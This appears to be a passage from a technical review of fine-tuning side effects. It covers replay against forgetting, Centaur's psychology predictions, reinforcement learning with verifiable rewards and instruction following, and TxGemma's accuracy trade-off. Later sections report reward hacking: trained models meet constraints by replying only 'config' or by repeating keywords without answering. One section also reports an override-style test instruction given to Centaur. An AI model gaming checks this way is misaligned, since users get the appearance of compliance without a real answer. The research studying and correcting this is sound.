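If the damage is mainly a changed habit, a developer can try to preserve the habit while teaching the facts. Shi and colleagues do this by having the original model answer 9,600 general prompts before fine-tuning begins. The prompts cover instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, each step combines 32 domain questions with 32 of these saved answers and minimises

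total loss = L_D + λ L_R

L_D = average of −log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

L_R = average of Σᵥ p₀(v | h) log [p₀(v | h) / p_θ(v | h)]

L_D is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new facts, where x is a question, yₜ is the token at position t of its answer, and p_θ is the probability given by the model in training. L_R is the replay loss. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀, at every point h in the saved answers. Each h consists of a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, and v runs over every possible next token. The sum over v is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight λ, set to 0.25, determines how much L_R counts relative to L_D.

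Suppose the original model begins its response to the request for a letter with "dear" with probability 0.9 and "please" with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning has reversed these figures. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76, which adds 0.44 to the loss at that point. Training can lower this penalty by restoring the original probabilities, without unlearning any biomedicine.

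The penalty acts directly only on the text to which the developer applies it. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the short biomedical and engineering answers, the IFEval score still fell by 43 points, although this version covered only about a tenth as many tokens. The score fell by 14 points when they applied the penalty to text that the original model had generated without a prompt, and by 3 points when they applied it to the model's own answers to general instructions. In a version that trained directly on the saved tokens, replaying the model's own answers caused 3.1 points of forgetting, compared with 7.5 for the answers supplied with the same prompts. These results fit the view that developers need to protect the model's way of replying to requests.

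### Whether the loss was necessary

To compare methods, Shi and colleagues subtract forgetting from acquisition. Acquisition, A, is the gain on questions about the new facts, in percentage points. Forgetting, F, is the average fall across the five general tests, with any improvement counted as zero. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

standard fine-tuning: A − F = 15.23 − 28.07 = −12.84

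replay: A − F = 15.49 − 2.44 = 13.05

At least 91 percent of the forgetting under standard fine-tuning was therefore avoidable. Replay uses more computing because it processes about ten times as many tokens from saved answers as from domain answers. The biomedical runs still took only 2.22 hours of processor time per model at most, plus the time to generate the saved answers once.

The remaining 2.44 points could still reflect a genuine trade-off. The researchers tested this in one domain by raising λ from 0.25 to 4. With Qwen3-4B, forgetting fell from 1.40 to 1.17 points, but acquisition fell from 9.96 to 7.42. With SmolLM3-3B, acquisition also fell and forgetting did not improve. Stronger protection therefore reduced learning and did little to reduce forgetting, though differences of a fraction of a point could easily be chance on tests of this size.

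The score also gives equal weight to a point of learning and a point of forgetting. A company that will only ask biomedical questions might not care about forgetting. Replay has the best score of the methods in the next table if a point of forgetting counts for more than 0.31 of a point of learning.

### Low-rank adaptation and other remedies

Many developers avoid changing all of a model's weights and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze each weight matrix W and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

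W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. This saves memory and restricts how the model can change, so it might also protect old abilities.

Compared with standard fine-tuning, LoRA halved the forgetting but cut the learning by two thirds. Models lost 2.7 points on the general tests for each point they gained on new facts, up from 1.8 under standard fine-tuning. SmolLM3-3B learned nothing about energy and engineering with LoRA and still lost 14.9 points. Restricting the number of trainable weights does not determine which behaviour the model keeps, so even a small adapter can make every reply shorter.

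| Method | What it changes | Acquisition | Forgetting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | −12.8 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 5.1 | 13.7 | −8.6 |
| DFT | Gives more weight to tokens the model already finds likely | 2.9 | 30.6 | −27.7 |
| Domain-KL | Applies the replay penalty to the domain answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −6.5 |
| SDFT | Trains on the model's own replies, guided by a copy that sees a correct answer | 8.5 | 14.2 | −5.6 |
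| Self-Rewrite | Has the original model reword the domain answers | 12.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| RAFT | Refines the answers and keeps the model close to the original | 16.2 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| InstructReplay | Replays the model's answers to general prompts | 15.5 | 2.4 | 13.1 |

Self-Rewrite and RAFT, the strongest alternatives, bring the training answers closer to the model's usual style. Their results also support the habit explanation, since the model can learn the same facts with less disturbance when the wording is more familiar.

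Model merging is a different kind of remedy. After fine-tuning, the developer averages the new weights with the original ones, hoping to keep most of the facts and the old behaviour. This requires no saved answers or further training. Shi and colleagues did not include merging in their comparison, so their results do not show how it would rank.

The study also tested only three models, each with three or four billion parameters, and trained them for 300 steps, so larger models and longer runs could behave differently. The learning rate and other settings might suit some methods better than others, and LoRA in particular might learn more with longer training. Replay's advantage over the best alternative was statistically clear for all three models in biomedicine but for none in energy and engineering. The general tests also resemble the replayed prompts, and replay may give less protection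 to abilities that those prompts do not exercise, such as refusing dangerous requests or working with very long documents.

### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They trained low-rank adapters that added only 0.15 percent to the model's 70 billion parameters. The training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text.

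Each text contains the instructions given to a participant, followed by a record of the session. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. For each tree, the record gives a description, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points. Binz and colleagues computed the loss only on the participants' choices, so training rewarded Centaur for predicting the next key press and nothing else.

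Centaur predicted people's choices well. On people whose data it had not seen, its average loss was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent. The loss was 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models, which psychologists build for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when a story about magic carpets replaced familiar instructions about spaceships, and when a two-option task was given a third option.

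Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's scores on general benchmarks remained stable, and some improved. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, trained on Psych-101, and reports a measurable decline in abilities far from the training data. Together, these results suggest that narrow fine-tuning need not damage a large model as badly as it damaged the small ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to size alone.

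### Did Centaur understand its instructions?

Centaur's critics doubt that its accuracy shows that it understands the instructions. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat cognitive models when given only the participant's earlier choices, with no description of the task. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can make good predictions from these patterns alone.

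Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. They tested three changes: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always output J, whatever came before or after, and to put this rule above all others. A model that followed the order would have predicted J every time.

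If Centaur had followed the instruction and given J a probability of 0.99 while participants pressed J half the time, its average loss would have been 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing between two keys. Instead, it predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also outperformed them on all four without any instructions, and on two when given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

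The experiment shows that Centaur did not follow the false order, but not necessarily that it failed to understand it. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the text after the order still recorded a real participant's choices. After a few trials, that record showed someone who pressed both keys and was not following the order. A perfect predictor that understood every word would also have stopped predicting J. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that failed to understand the order from one that correctly predicted that the participant would ignore it.

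Centaur did not ignore the instructions completely, since its predictions were significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the three altered versions. Liu and Ding suggest that this may be partly because the original text was more like Centaur's training data.

Centaur is a good example of a model that predicts accurately without following instructions, but the experiment does not show that fine-tuning weakened an ability Llama already had. Liu and Ding compared Centaur's performance in the altered conditions with Llama's on the original text, and did not report how Llama responded to the false instruction. Binz and colleagues also started from the pretrained version of Llama, which may never have followed such instructions reliably.

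Press coverage made the result sound simpler than it was. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the false instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur continued to choose the correct answers. The instruction was actually to output J, and the score measured agreement with people's choices, whether or not those choices were good. The article includes a useful outside view from Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute. He noted that the critics tested only four tasks, but Burr thought they had shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the critique by publication.

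### What the predictions depend on

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation more widely, with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They removed information from the text in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss is 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, R is 0.20/0.24, or roughly 0.84.

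That was in fact the average R after they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. It fell to −0.26 when they left only the choices and a minimal list of the options. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5 percent of the total loss, hiding the details for 75.7 percent and removing the rest of the text for 11.7 percent. Earlier choices alone were enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

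These models were therefore doing more than continuing a pattern of key presses. However, 75.7 percent is probably too high an estimate of how much useful information the details contained. A well-calibrated model that lacks information should guess, which gives an R of zero. A negative R means that the models made confident but wrong predictions, which suggests that the unfamiliar wording itself made their predictions worse.

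The small effect of the instructions is also ambiguous. In the garden experiment, the record states that a participant rejected a tree, got no points and would have earned 50 by planting it. A few such lines are enough to work out the task, so a model would lose little accuracy without the instructions, whether it understood them perfectly or had never used them.

Models that perform almost equally well on familiar experiments can differ greatly in how well they handle new ones. Oh and Gobet matched their reproduction of Centaur with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, provided that its adapters had a high enough rank. When they compared eight models on new participants in known experiments, the average losses ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better.

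Predicting a participant's next choice is also easier than simulating the participant for a whole session. In a prediction test, the model is given the person's actual choice after every trial. In a simulation, it continues from its own choices, so its errors can build up. Binz and colleagues ran this kind of simulation in three experiments and found the behaviour humanlike. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) had Centaur generate its own behaviour in tasks that included learning after a change in rewards, and found that behaviour less humanlike than the model's predictive accuracy would suggest.

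*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) asks whether accurate prediction shows that a model works the way people do. It focuses on the two-step task, in which a participant chooses one of two rockets, lands on one of two planets and then chooses an alien who may hold treasure. Each rocket goes to one planet 70 percent of the time and to the other 30 percent. Someone who wins treasure after a rare trip should consider taking the other rocket next time, because it reaches that planet more often.

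The researchers list the mechanisms psychologists think people use in this task, including learning a little from each result, planning based on the chances of reaching each planet, and holding a few items in memory. By their count, Centaur has only the ability to retain information during the task, which accounts for a sixth of the total weighting. Their standard is strict. For example, they count Centaur as failing to learn from each result because the model's weights do not change during a session, although its predictions can still change as the record grows.

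Da Pelo and colleagues also tested five general language models that had not been trained on Psych-101, giving them information about the task and its rewards. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If the result holds, a model that makes good use of a task description may not need fine-tuning to predict people's choices on this task. But the comparison is rough, and the researchers caution against treating the figures as strictly comparable with Centaur's. They could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They also used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, so the counts are a poor guide to its actual probabilities.

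*Centaur: A model without a theory* likewise argues that predicting choices does not explain them, and reports that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Neither those instructions nor the false order to output J shows what Centaur would do with sensible instructions that change how people behave. The magic-carpet test does not show this either, because it changed the story but not the best strategy. A better test would give two groups in the garden experiment the same practice trials, but tell one group to earn as many points as possible and the other to earn as few as possible. Centaur would then predict each person's first choices after practice. If its predictions differed between the groups as people's choices did, it would have to be using the instructions, because nothing else in the text would distinguish the groups.

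## How training for correct answers affects obedience to instructions

Instruction following can also weaken when a model is trained without example answers to copy, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Experiments in 2025 found that models trained this way to improve at mathematics usually respected word limits less often than before.

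### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a user wants a problem solved in fewer than 100 words, and the model makes four attempts: two wrong, one correct in 80 words and one correct in 400. A program that checks only the final answer gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.5. Both correct attempts are 0.5 above the average, so training reinforces the 400-word solution as much as the 80-word one. A correct answer in the wrong language or format would earn the same reward.

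Rewarding only correct answers would not by itself make the model less obedient, but obedience falls if ignoring the instruction helps the model get the answer right. Suppose the model is told to use fewer than 100 words. If attempts under that limit are correct 50 percent of the time and longer ones 70 percent, training favours the longer ones because they receive more reward on average. Obedience can also drift when the training problems contain no instructions, because the reward then does nothing to preserve it.

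Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, puts the problem formally:

R_true = R_train + R_missing

R_train is what the developer rewards, such as correctness, and R_missing is what the user also wants, such as the right format. Suppose that at some point in its replies the model could take a step that matches its usual behaviour on R_train and improves on it on R_missing. Then even if the model is perfect as measured by R_train, it falls short as measured by R_true. Xu calls this the "clever slacker" problem. The proof shows only that the model could do better, not that training will make it worse than before. To explain a decline, Xu adds that the model's capacity goes to the rewarded skill while the unrewarded one degrades.

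Xu proposes a second reward for following instructions. If two replies are equally correct, even a tiny bonus makes the obedient one the better choice, so the best behaviour switches abruptly (the "cliff" of the title). Many developers also reward some randomness during training, and then the size of the bonus matters. In Xu's formula for this case, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is its expected reward and α controls the randomness. With two equally correct options and α at 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 raises the obedient option's probability from 50 to 52.5 percent, and a bonus of 0.1 raises it to 73 percent. If obedience reduces accuracy, the bonus must outweigh the loss. In the word-limit example, it would have to exceed 0.2, the difference between 70 and 50 percent.

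### Comparing 23 reasoning models

Fu and colleagues named the problem in their May 2025 study, MathIF, which described a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. They added constraints to 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school exercises to competition questions. The 15 basic constraints concern length, wording, format, and how a reply begins or ends. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three.

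None of the 23 reasoning models did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.71 percent of cases. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | All constraints met | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
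| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1% | 46.9% | 37.1% |

The larger Qwen3 models are among both the most obedient and the most correct. Across all 23 models, the correlation between the first two columns is about +0.77, whereas a simple trade-off would produce a negative correlation. A trade-off could still exist within each model, because a developer with more data and better methods can improve both abilities at once.

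Fu and colleagues also sorted the replies of four models by whether they were correct and whether they met the constraints. Few replies met both criteria, which they took as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But this is weak evidence when both scores are low. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36 percent of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 22 percent. If correctness were unrelated to meeting the constraints, 8 percent of its replies would meet both criteria, 28 percent would only be correct and 14 percent would only meet the constraints.

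The last two columns of the table show that adding constraints made 21 of the 23 models solve fewer problems. This drop measures the effect of handling an instruction and a problem in the same reply, rather than the effect of training. It varied greatly between models. QwQ-32B lost 2 points of correctness and met all the constraints in 40 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost 21 points and met them all in only 17 percent.

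### The same model before and after training

The better evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' own training runs, which used a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They started from four base models and trained each in three ways: by reinforcement learning alone, by supervised fine-tuning on 18,000 worked solutions from QwQ-32B, and by both in turn. All 12 resulting models met the full set of constraints less often than the base model they came from. The results for reinforcement learning alone were:

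| Base model | All constraints met, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 10.5% | 13.6% → 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% → 8.3% | 18.9% → 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% → 7.9% | 20.7% → 32.6% |

Instruction following fell in all four cases, but three of the falls were small, at two, four and eight replies out of 420 problems, compared with 23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models also followed few instructions before training, so their scores could not have fallen much.

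In another version, Fu and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then met all the constraints in 14.5 percent of cases, close to its original score, but its mathematics score was 24.8 percent instead of 28.4. The bonus did not help the two Qwen2.5-Math models. It did not test Xu's proposal, because it rewarded the markers and not the constraints.

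In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on written-out reasoning. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 32.8 to 34.9. Its IFEval score fell only from 73.9 to 72.3 percent, but on FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request one at a time, the share of replies that met every constraint fell from 55.1 to 49.4 percent. A model may therefore lose some of its ability to follow instructions when it learns to reason, though this run used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

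### Longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. In their tests, replies with longer reasoning broke more constraints. However, models also broke more constraints on hard problems, where they probably reason longer, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern.

They therefore changed the length of the reasoning directly. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to finish reasoning about a primary-school problem, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. The share of constraints it met fell as they raised the number of extensions from two to eight. They also gave the same model further reinforcement learning with different limits on the length of its attempts, and attempts over the limit received no reward.

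| Longest attempt allowed | All constraints met | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| (before this training) | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained almost 4 points in mathematics and met the constraints on one fewer problem than before. With the limit doubled, it met the constraints on 11 fewer problems still and made no further gain in mathematics. Most of the decline in instruction following was therefore not necessary for the gain in accuracy.

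Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning helped some models follow it. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on the constraints from 43.8 to 59.3 percent but lowered its correctness from 70.0 to 63.8 percent. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of individual constraints met rose by less than one percentage point, while correctness fell from 51.9 to 30.0 percent.

Some models let the user switch written reasoning on or off, so its effect can be tested without retraining. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval in both modes. Reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three of Tencent's Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left a fourth unchanged.

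These averages are small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. With Qwen3, reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordinating parts of the reply, but lowered it by 8.5 points on constraints of exact form, where one stray comma means failure. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some difference between them was inevitable, but their pass rates also moved in opposite directions in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from longer final answers, which have more room for mistakes. When the answers with and without reasoning differed in length by no more than 30 percent, the loss shrank to 1.6 points.

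### Rewarding obedience as well as correctness

Ren and colleagues tested rewarding a model for both correct answers and following instructions. They mixed instructions carrying up to five constraints with about 6,400 mathematics and science problems. A correct solution received a reward of 1, while a reply to an instruction received its average score across the constraints. A program checked constraints such as valid JSON, and a small trained model scored softer ones such as imitating an author's style.

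They trained that small model without human labels or a stronger model. They had the reasoning model reply to an instruction with, say, three constraints, and to the same instruction with only the first two. The first reply probably meets the third constraint and the second probably does not, so they used the first as a positive example and the second as a negative one.

After this training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 61.7 to 71.7 percent on IFEval, and its average on the six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0. Its scores fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points on two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, but it made gains elsewhere. The version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to reason also improved. It reached 83.9 percent on IFEval and averaged 35.3 on the six tests, compared with 73.9 and 32.8 for the original model. On FollowBench, it scored 52.7 percent, still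 slightly below the original.

Rewarding a model for following instructions can work quickly if it already follows them some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models, one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, passed IFEval prompts over 20 percent more often when given 64 tries instead of one. Some extra passes are luck, since a reply can avoid commas by accident, but reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes to build on.

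Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, count weaker instruction following among the side effects of this training. They do not consider these effects inevitable, and note that supervised training on long reasoning has similar ones. They recommend that developers reward models for following instructions or format, or at least test for this separately.

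Two other remedies do not use such a reward. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) improves a reasoning model's instruction following by merging models without retraining, while preserving the format of its reasoning. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) addresses instructions about the reasoning itself. Its method finds the first place where the model broke an instruction, corrects the text there and trains the model on the correction. GRPO, by contrast, usually gives a whole attempt a single score, which does not show where the violation occurred. The method improved obedience and largely preserved the model's other skills.

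### Constraints that the model has not practised

A model may learn a test's particular constraints instead of learning to follow instructions. To check for this, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on IFBench, although many much smaller models scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

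Pyatkin and colleagues then trained a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B with a reward for meeting constraints. The training constraints came from IFEval and a new set that does not overlap with IFBench. The table also includes a version with a second reward, described below.

| Test | Before | Reward for constraints | With second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
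| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality of replies) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |

Training with the first reward improved obedience even on unfamiliar constraints and barely affected performance in mathematics, but the general quality of replies fell sharply. One prompt was a problem about how a flower shop should price its pots to maximise profit, and the reply had to include certain keywords and contain at least 972 words. An over-trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold without attempting the problem.

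This is the incomplete-reward problem in reverse. The program checked the constraints but not the content, so training did not reward the model for answering the question. The second reward uses a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Replies that receive any reward for meeting the constraints gain 1 point if their preference score exceeds 7 and lose 0.5 otherwise. Adding it restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

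*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five training set-ups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Rewarding the models only for meeting constraints raised their average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, but the average quality of their replies, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. In one case, the user asked for some code to be explained without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a full explanation within the limit. After training, the model met the limit by replying only with the word "config".

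Yoon and colleagues show that most of this loss of quality was avoidable, though some may not be, because the raters judged each reply as an answer to the request without its constraints. In their method, CALIF, the original model answers each training request twice, with and without the constraints. The researchers then use the same model to calculate how probable each answer is as a reply to the request alone. A new attempt receives a bonus if it meets at least one constraint and its probability lies between those of the two answers. If its probability is lower, it receives only its reward for constraints, and if it is higher, it receives nothing. The upper limit matters because models can make text more probable by repeating themselves. When the researchers rewarded probability directly, one model's average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its quality fell by half.

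CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6 percent and kept quality at 4.6. It increased obedience less than half as much as the simpler reward did, but some of the simpler reward's gain came from replies like "config".

### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer models still break instructions often, particularly unfamiliar ones. *STAIF* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2 fully complied with 86.4 percent of IFEval prompts but only 39.7 percent of IFBench prompts. High scores can also be misleading, because a reply can follow an instruction and still be a poor answer. When Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Raters gave this reply 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint.

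The most demanding recent comparison, from November, is *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It spreads up to three IFBench constraints over conversations with four to ten user messages and scores the final reply. It includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among 14 models, meeting every constraint in 48.4 percent of tasks. The average was 25.1 percent, although most of the open models ran with their reasoning switched off. The average fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 12.5 percent with three.

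On this test, the models followed instructions better when they reasoned more, contrary to the 2025 claim that more reasoning means less obedience. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3 to 37.6 percent and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0 to 28.0 percent. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 12.7 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1 percent at its highest. With reasoning on, the Qwen3.5 models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per reply instead of about 700. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before answering. This fits Senthil Kumar's finding that reasoning helps with counting and coordination, both of which many IFBench constraints require.

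The distance between an instruction and the reply also mattered little. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those stated just before the final reply, which is evidence against Fu and colleagues' explanation, at least for conversations of this length. These comparisons show that reasoning while answering need not reduce a model's obedience. But none of them tests the same model before and after training for correct answers, so they don't show how much obedience the models lost or gained when they were trained to reason.

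Current models follow instructions about tone, role or audience much more easily than exact rules of form. The 14 models met 90.6 percent of individual requirements of the first kind, as judged by other language models, compared with 37.5 percent of the constraints that a program checked. But a typical task judged by language models had about seven requirements, and even the best model met all of them in only 76.5 percent of tasks.

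## How much accuracy a drug-discovery model gave up to converse

The comparison of reasoning models did not show how much accuracy a developer must give up to keep a specialised model usable. TxGemma, the family of models that answered "(B)" to the question about the blood-brain barrier, allows an unusually direct measurement because Google trained one version only to predict and another to predict and converse. Wang and colleagues tested both on the same 66 tasks.

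### The tasks and the two versions

The tasks come from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets on drug development. In 36 of them the model answers a yes/no question, such as whether a drug would pass a phase 1 clinical trial. In 29 it predicts a number, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In the last it names the ingredients needed to make a molecule. The training sets range from 196 examples to 1.4 million.

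A typical prompt contains an instruction, two or three sentences of background, and a question that includes the molecule or protein as a string of letters. The model replies with "(A)" or "(B)", with a whole number from 0 to 1000 that represents a position on the task's scale, or with a chemical structure. For the tests, the researchers added to each prompt the ten solved examples most similar to the case in question.

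Wang and colleagues made TxGemma-Predict, the version for prediction, by fine-tuning Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 7 million therapeutic examples. Training covered 67 billion tokens, or 12 passes through the data. TxGemma-Chat, which comes in the two larger sizes, was trained on the same number of tokens, but only 30 percent of its data was therapeutic. The rest was general requests and replies.

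### What the conversational version lost

On the median task, Chat scored 10.69 percent lower than Predict at 27 billion parameters and 10.32 percent lower at 9 billion, in relative terms. The larger Chat still beat Gemma-2-27B, which had no therapeutic training, by a median of 29.67 percent. Google's launch announcement, *Introducing TxGemma*, describes the loss as small. The table shows how much the loss varied among the 27-billion-parameter models.

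| Test | Measure | Gemma-2 | Chat | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the blood-brain barrier | AUROC | 0.546 | 0.861 | 0.907 |
| Acts against HIV | AUROC | 0.537 | 0.582 | 0.764 |
| Passes a phase 1 trial | AUROC | 0.553 | 0.557 | 0.622 |
| Causes cancer | Accuracy | 0.339 | 0.911 | 0.857 |
| Strength of binding to a protein (Ki) | Correlation | −0.027 | 0.211 | 0.676 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Accuracy | 0.754 | 0.739 | 0.536 |

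The loss looks larger when measured against guessing, which scores 0.5 on AUROC. On the 25 tasks that use AUROC, the median loss is 10 percent of the score but 24 percent of the advantage over guessing. On predicting activity against HIV, Chat lost more than two thirds of that advantage. Gemma-2 is also easy to beat, since its median AUROC on these tasks is only 0.53.

Chat's performance dropped most on numerical predictions, by a median of 17 percent compared with 10 percent on yes/no questions. On six of the numerical tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured values fell by more than half. One possible reason is that the training loss compares tokens, not the distance between numbers. If the right answer is 600, the loss doesn't penalize 599 less than 123 for being closer, so the model may need more training to learn the scale.

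Differences on single tasks can be misleading. Chat beat Predict on six tasks, including the one about cancer, but the cancer test set has 56 molecules and Chat's lead amounts to three of them. The overall loss is more reliable, because a second pair of models shows a similar one. This pair is among the models Google offers for download, which are separate versions trained only on data licensed for commercial use. On the 60 tasks reported for those versions, the larger Chat model's median loss is about 13 percent.

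Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy Chat lost more carefully than the conversational ability it gained. They illustrated that ability with sample dialogues and did not report a score for instruction following. On MMLU, Chat came within two points of Gemma-2, while Predict was 22 points behind, or 43 percent of Gemma-2's advantage over guessing. But MMLU does not test conversation, because the model only ranks four options. Some of Predict's drop may also come from its training on millions of answers that were always "(A)" or "(B)", which could have made it underrate options C and D.

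### Less practice or a real conflict

Chat may have predicted worse simply because it was trained on less therapeutic data. If the 30 percent is a share of tokens, Chat was trained on about 20 billion therapeutic tokens (3.6 passes through the data) and Predict on 67 billion (12 passes). Training a predictor on 20 billion therapeutic tokens and nothing else would help separate this effect from that of learning to converse. So would training Chat on about 223 billion tokens in total, which would give it as many therapeutic tokens as Predict. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison, so the 10 percent is the loss from their particular recipe and could be well above the minimum.

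TxGemma's results suggest that Chat's lower accuracy isn't due to a lack of capacity to learn both prediction and conversation. The smallest Predict model, with 2 billion parameters, scored better than the 27-billion-parameter Chat on 54 of the 66 tasks. If 2 billion parameters are enough to predict that well, a model more than ten times as large probably has room for conversation too.

Developers may need much less general data than Chat received. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models on text from a single domain and mixed in a small share, p, of the original pretraining data. They found that the rise in the model's loss on general text follows

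forgetting = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to each domain. Adding general data therefore reduces forgetting as if the model were larger. For medical abstracts, B is 523 and α is 0.78, so a 1 percent share of general data acts like making the model 6.2 times as large, which divides the first term by about 4.2. The loss on the new domain barely changed.

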